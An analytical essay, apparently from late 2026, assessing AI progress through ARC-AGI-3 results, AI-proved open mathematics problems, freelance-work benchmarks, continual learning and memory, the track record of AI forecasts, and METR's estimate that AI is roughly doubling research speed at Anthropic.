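ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the board and plan ahead. In effect, Astra wrote down a world model during the game, whereas LeCun's JEPA systems learn one in training. Written rules are enough for a game on a grid, so the result weakens LeCun's argument about planning more than his argument about the physical world.

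Other researchers had already shown that models could play this way if software required them to. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against every move so far, and use the program to plan. Two Claude models together reached about 99 percent without any change to their weights. This is weaker evidence than Astra's score, because Zeng and colleagues used the public games, reran the low-scoring ones with a stronger model and kept the better result. The foundation can score 100 percent on the public games with a program that only replays people's moves.

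In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, accepted this kind of help when it came from general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them and the cost. He ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction is sensible. A person can use working memory during the test, and it would be odd to call a model unintelligent because the testers kept erasing its memory.

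### How new the games were

Developers could have prepared their models for the test by training them on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles. A model can produce millions of training examples by generating new puzzles in the same style, checking its own solutions and keeping the ones that work. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green. That is correct in ARC puzzles, but the instructions had not mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which colour.

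For this reason the foundation made most of the secret games unlike the public ones. A company could still invent games for practice, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did. A rise from 0.4 to 99.9 percent in four months is fast enough to make some practice of this kind plausible.

A system can also do fairly well on a test of unfamiliar problems, such as the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, without being generally capable. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36 percent on the public leaderboard. A network that small can presumably do almost nothing else. In the foundation's competition for systems that run without an internet connection, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, and the winner on ARC-AGI-3 reached 73 percent.

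Practice on similar games would explain why Astra was good at exploring and testing ideas, but it still had to work out the rules of a secret game. It did so in fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded, and those people had often played video games before too. Nobody can literally satisfy "without any prior training", so on a reasonable reading Astra's result meets LeCun's criterion for small artificial worlds with simple rules.

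### Open problems in mathematics

ARC games are easy problems in a strange setting, while open problems in mathematics belong to a familiar field but have no known answer. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about whether a suitable collection of loops can use every link in a network exactly twice, but it scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low score puzzled the company.

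The autumn results were much bigger. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Because the proof already existed, the translation shows an ability to sustain long work more than it shows originality.

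*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), gives the best overall count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The count does not support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one lucky find can settle a question. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

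A ranking by mentions favours famous problems over deep ones, and people contributed to many of the results, to varying degrees. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify the proof.

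Such a proof fits the line LeCun borrowed from Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. The proof was not in the training data, because nobody had found one. The model had long training in mathematics, but so does every mathematician, and generations of them had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis with most of the same tools and literature. If solving such a problem counts as using accumulated knowledge rather than intelligence, the same must be true when a person does it.

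LeCun could make a better reply, that mathematics is a special case. *ARC-AGI-3* argues similarly that reasoning models succeed where their training covers the subject well and they get exact feedback on whether they are right, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject. This overstates the contrast with people, since a brilliant geometer who has never read any tax law will reason badly about tax. The point about feedback is more serious. A proof checker gives the system an exact signal of success, and an ARC game does so at the end of every level, so success in either doesn't show what happens without such a signal.

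Vinyals's statement that models do not produce real breakthroughs was reasonable in May, but it no longer holds for mathematics. He may have meant finding the question or the new concept, which is what Hassabis means by his Einstein test. People had posed all of the famous problems long before models worked on them. In Faisal's report, the foundation says that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

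### Work without an answer key

Most paid work cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent.

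In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

Astra scored almost perfectly on games that nobody had explained to it, yet it matched a professional on only about one ordinary freelance job in five. The ability to work out new rules may count for less in paid work than the foundation hoped, but it is more likely that the work also depends on many other things. Clients' briefs are vague, any of dozens of details can spoil a finished project, and the model gets no signal when its work would satisfy the client. A low score on the index is weak support for LeCun because professionals mostly do these projects with skills they already have. It shows that models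 are unreliable, which doesn't mean they are unable to handle unfamiliar problems.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The gap is real, and it exists because developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because the two kinds of task have no common scale, even if comparing the Riemann hypothesis with a botched freelance project makes it seem so. On the index, performance on open-ended work improved faster in 2026 than almost anyone would have guessed from a score of 2.5 percent. Open-ended abilities may be following the verifiable ones with a delay.

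Users describe the same unevenness. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after giving it tasks that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. Mowshowitz thinks the model is no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but is better at very long or very hard tasks. This fits the index, where Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on whole projects.

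### Why fixed weights make lasting learning hard

Vinyals's other criticism is that models cannot learn from experience, an ability called continual learning. A developer could in principle keep training a model after its release on the new data it receives each day. But the same weights serve many skills, so a change that improves one skill can damage another.

A little mathematics shows how. Let *w* be the weights, and let *L*new and *L*old be the model's errors on a new task and an old one. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which an error rises fastest, so training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction:

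Δ*w* = −η ∇*L*new

The effect of this step on the old task is approximately

Δ*L*old ≈ −η (∇*L*old · ∇*L*new)

The old error also falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because the product in brackets is positive, but it rises if they point in opposite directions and the product is negative. Nothing in the calculation prevents this increase, so over many steps the model can lose the old skill almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The problem is smaller in ordinary training because developers mix examples of every skill together, whereas a model that learned only from one user's work would have no such mixture.

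Engineers can reduce the damage by continuing to train the model on old examples, or by freezing most of the weights and training a small additional set. Both methods cost money. Companies also serve millions of customers with one set of weights, and a model that changed every day would no longer be the one they had tested for safety. A person may learn from burning a hand once, but training usually needs many examples to change a network's behaviour reliably.

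Some systems change their weights to deal with a new problem. In "test-time training", software briefly trains the model on variations of a puzzle's own examples before the model answers. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this technique with a breakthrough in 2024, a score of 53.5 percent on the first ARC test, and the winning team of 2025 also used it. Forgetting mattered little because the systems only had to solve ARC puzzles. It would matter more for an assistant that has to remain good at law and French while it learns a company's accounts.

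### What memory replaces

Companies have mostly avoided the problem by giving the model a better record of past events instead of changing its weights. The clearest demonstration is the experiment reported in OpenAI's July 2026 article. In ARC Prize's set-up at the time, the software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record when the text passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the model could look back at about forty frames, fewer than some levels take to finish.

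OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and, instead of having old text deleted, summarised it and continued from the summary, a method called "compaction". On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that an average human tester scored 48 percent.

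The headline claim that this beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent is doubtful, because that score appears to come from the harder semi-private games. But the comparison between the model's own two runs is convincing. Both runs used identical weights, so much of the apparent inability to learn came from software that repeatedly discarded what the model had learned. The same problem explains part of the difference between Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

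Summaries lose detail, and a model cannot always tell in advance which details it will need. Alexis Fox and co-authors address this with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it by writing code. According to Faisal, their work won first place for research papers in the foundation's 2026 competition.

Models can also use notes to carry lessons from one session to the next. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, let models replay the public ARC games with notes they had made in earlier runs. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all 183 levels with a score of 100, and its move count fell from 7,891 in one such run to 7,189 in a later one. Agno also offers a mode in which a model starts with another model's notes.

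This is useful, and for many jobs it may be all that an employer wants, but it is a narrower ability than the one Vinyals and Hassabis find missing. A player with notes from the same game is partly following a walkthrough, whereas the ARC testers saw each game only once. Notes are also a poor way to pass on a skill like judging whether a patient looks ill, which doctors acquire over thousands of cases and can only partly explain. In 2026 the best systems became very good at learning the rules of a new situation while they had the record of it in front of them. Evidence is still lacking that a deployed model can build up a skill like the doctors' over months and keep its old ones.

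## How forecasts have fared and what the pace of progress implies

The forecasts in the May coverage came from individuals, several of whom had companies to fund. Researchers have also collected predictions from thousands of AI specialists and experienced forecasters. Enough of those predictions have passed their target dates to show that AI advanced faster than these groups expected on most outcomes that can be scored.

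### What surveys of researchers found

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

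These answers contradict each other, because an occupation consists of tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, since both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would buy. Most likely, "task" made people think of translating a page or writing a program, while "occupation" made them think of a nurse or a judge, whose work involves trust and responsibility. The people who answered about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had tried to think of one that machines would take over last, which would make most people more cautious.

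The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than the gap between Musk's and Hassabis's forecasts. The dates also moved a lot between surveys. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The 2023 figures still circulate as "what experts think", but they predate the first reasoning models and were never very stable.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a newer survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers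 were wrong by about 28 years on a question less than two years old. They may not be as wrong about AGI, since checkable answers have helped AI most in mathematics, but the error makes it hard to put much weight on their other distant dates.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, have moved the same way. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about fifty years away, but by the end of 2024 it had fallen to around 2031. The site's definition of AGI includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In that respect it is harder to meet than Hassabis's standard of "cognitive abilities", yet the volunteers' median was still close to his date.

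### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed that article and the formal predictions that he and others had made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
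| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
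| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters, and Todd: small so far | Small so far |

Todd expected faster progress than most on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

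He gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees the 2-point rise and expects a score of 10 percent to reach only 12 next will guess far too low.

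Todd's scoring is good evidence against the idea that insiders' forecasts are mostly hype, but it is weaker evidence about AGI than it appears. The same faster trend pushed up nearly all the measures, so the forecasters made something closer to one large error than five separate ones. Most of the measures also concern tasks with checkable answers. The forecasters correctly expected little change in the economy. A person can underestimate how soon AI will pass a mathematics test and still be right about how soon it will learn a new job, or even expect that too early.

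The verdict also depends on which predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims. By August, only one of the five that had fallen due had come true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two results are compatible because test scores exceeded the forecasts, while bold claims about what AI would do in the world by a certain date mostly came true late or not at all. Todd's rule of thumb accounts for such delays by multiplying a company leader's timeline by one to three. Applied to Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years, it gives a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. This is a rough use of a rule Todd derived from much shorter forecasts,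 but it probably gives a fairer error bar than one year.

It is also unclear whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, and neither beat simple algorithms, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Such algorithms generally extend a trend, and people disagree about AI largely because they disagree about which trend to extend.

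Even specialists who follow AI progress every week have trouble keeping up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on 14 January about the length of software tasks that the best AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length was then about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by December. By early March, the estimate for a new model was already twelve hours. But the test had so few long tasks left that the 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was becoming hard to say how wrong she had been.

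### The AI Futures Project brings its dates forward

The most detailed forecasts of the next few years come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought a later arrival was more likely than not.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the group, graded the scenario in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At the 65 percent pace, AI's takeover of research, which the scenario puts in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

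The group's own dates have since moved earlier. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to the best human researchers in the world working without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the three forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter, and that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

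Less than three months later, the whole team expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually every task and automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to Hassabis's AGI and would arrive at least nine months before the start of his October window.

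The team's reasoning deserves some scepticism. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of their detailed simulation of AI progress gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now seemed to be. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in those the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Because the simulation gave such a low probability to something that seems to have happened, it may well be missing something, which would make its remaining predictions less reliable. The team looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they drew on separate evidence.

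### AI that speeds up AI research

That company is Anthropic, and the information concerns recursive self-improvement, in which researchers use each model to help build a more useful successor. This is the main reason AGI might arrive sooner than past trends suggest.

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the help AI gives to its own development grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before. The second takes about eight months, the third about six, and all the generations together, however many there are, fit into 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 months. In practice something would stop the speedup long before the end, but a great deal could happen first. If the difficulty of each new generation instead rises as fast as the tools improve, every generation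 takes twelve months and progress stays steady.

In August 2025 the evaluation group METR summarised the state of opinion in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Some economic models implied that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, but experts disagreed considerably. The study suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade".

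From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

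The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Every version shows an acceleration, but at 1.1 it would hardly matter. An AP report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but omitted that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks.

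METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might hold research back. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, and that one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. METR had a colleague without this conflict of interest review the team member's contribution, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

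A company about to sell shares has a reason to look fast, but Anthropic's public statements had been on the low side. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

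The result surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, since people at the laboratories had been saying as much for months. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR measured a company whose people work much faster with AI, which is still some way from the full automation that Musk predicted by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

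### What could hold the acceleration back

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double: 1 + 3 = 2 × (1 + 1). Cotra allows a range of two to three.
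2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing for experiments stays on its old path, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. Two to three times the discoveries then require about four to nine times the work.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster, so after some months the boost has to be larger still. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

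Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a boost to their productivity of about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra writes that if the boost keeps growing as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

By the same arithmetic, the loop could quickly become hard to sustain. For progress to be four times as fast as in the past, assuming equal contributions, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, and researchers would need to do 49 times the work, even if the problems got no harder. Whether the loop speeds up or settles down depends on how easily better models can supply increases of that size.

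O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding will not be enough. AI can help a team write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but testing the idea still takes cluster time, electricity and clean data, so the team ends up waiting for machines instead of programmers. This is a reason not to extend METR's estimate into 2027, but it doesn't undermine the estimate itself, which measures overall progress and so already includes time spent waiting for machines. If waiting for experiments takes up half of every research cycle, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of discovery. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, because it assumes that extra thinking can always replace some of the experiments. This is true to a degree, since researchers with better judgment run fewer useless experiments, and AI may acquire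 that judgment too.

Some of the experiments needed for AGI can't be sped up with more computing power. For example, finding out whether a system keeps what it learns over six months on a job takes about six months, unless a shorter test turns out to be a reliable substitute.

Outsiders cannot determine from the present evidence how soon bottlenecks will slow AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

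People may also choose to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. The AI Futures Project explicitly assumes no such slowdown in its dates, and Hassabis's date also depends on the race continuing.

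The effect of a doubling on Hassabis's forecast depends on how much of the remaining work AI can speed up. Suppose that in May 2026 AGI was four years away at the old pace. If AI doubled the speed of all the remaining work, AGI would arrive in mid-2028. If half of those four years went to things AI cannot speed up, such as long trials or the wait for a new idea, AGI would arrive in mid-2029. His October window is close to the second date. However, his May estimate may already have included some acceleration, in which case applying the full doubling to it would count that acceleration twice.

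### What waiting can show

It is tempting to say that time will tell. A calculation shows how much it would tell by the end of 2030. The numbers are an illustration and not anyone's stated odds. Take three forecasts at the start of 2027 and give each the same weight:

- a 50 percent chance of AGI in every year that begins without it
- a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, or about 16 percent a year if the risk is even
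- a median wait of 300 years, or about 0.23 percent a year

The chance of 2030 ending without AGI is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, under the first forecast, 50 percent under the second, and about 99 percent under the third. If that happens, each forecast's new weight is its old weight multiplied by this chance, then scaled so that the three weights add up to 100 percent. The table shows the weights year by year.

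| Forecast | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every year | 33% | 21% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% by the end of 2030 | 33% | 36% | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| Median of 300 years | 33% | 43% | 51% | 58% | 64% |

Four years without AGI reduce the shortest forecast's weight to almost nothing and leave the middle one's almost unchanged. The longest forecast's weight nearly doubles because it predicted that nothing would happen, much as Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions succeed when an event never comes. Hassabis's actual forecast would lose even less weight at first, because he gives AGI very little chance of arriving before late 2028. If 2031 also passed without AGI, his May version would be hard to defend.

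Evidence that arrives before AGI can shift the weights on these forecasts more, and sooner, than the absence of AGI alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first two forecasts each imply a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2027 some company has a system that learns a job over several months without losing its old skills, and that the third implies only 5 percent. If such a system appears by then but AGI does not, the weight on the 300-year forecast falls to 6 percent. If neither appears, it rises to 64 percent, the same level it would reach after four years without AGI.

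Evidence helps decide between the forecasts only where they differ. Faster progress on well-specified tasks is weaker evidence against Brooks's forecast than it might seem, because he expects current methods to keep improving but stop short of AGI. A machine that learned on the job would be much stronger evidence, because he predicted in 2018 that AI would not have even a mouse's kind of continuous existence before 2030.
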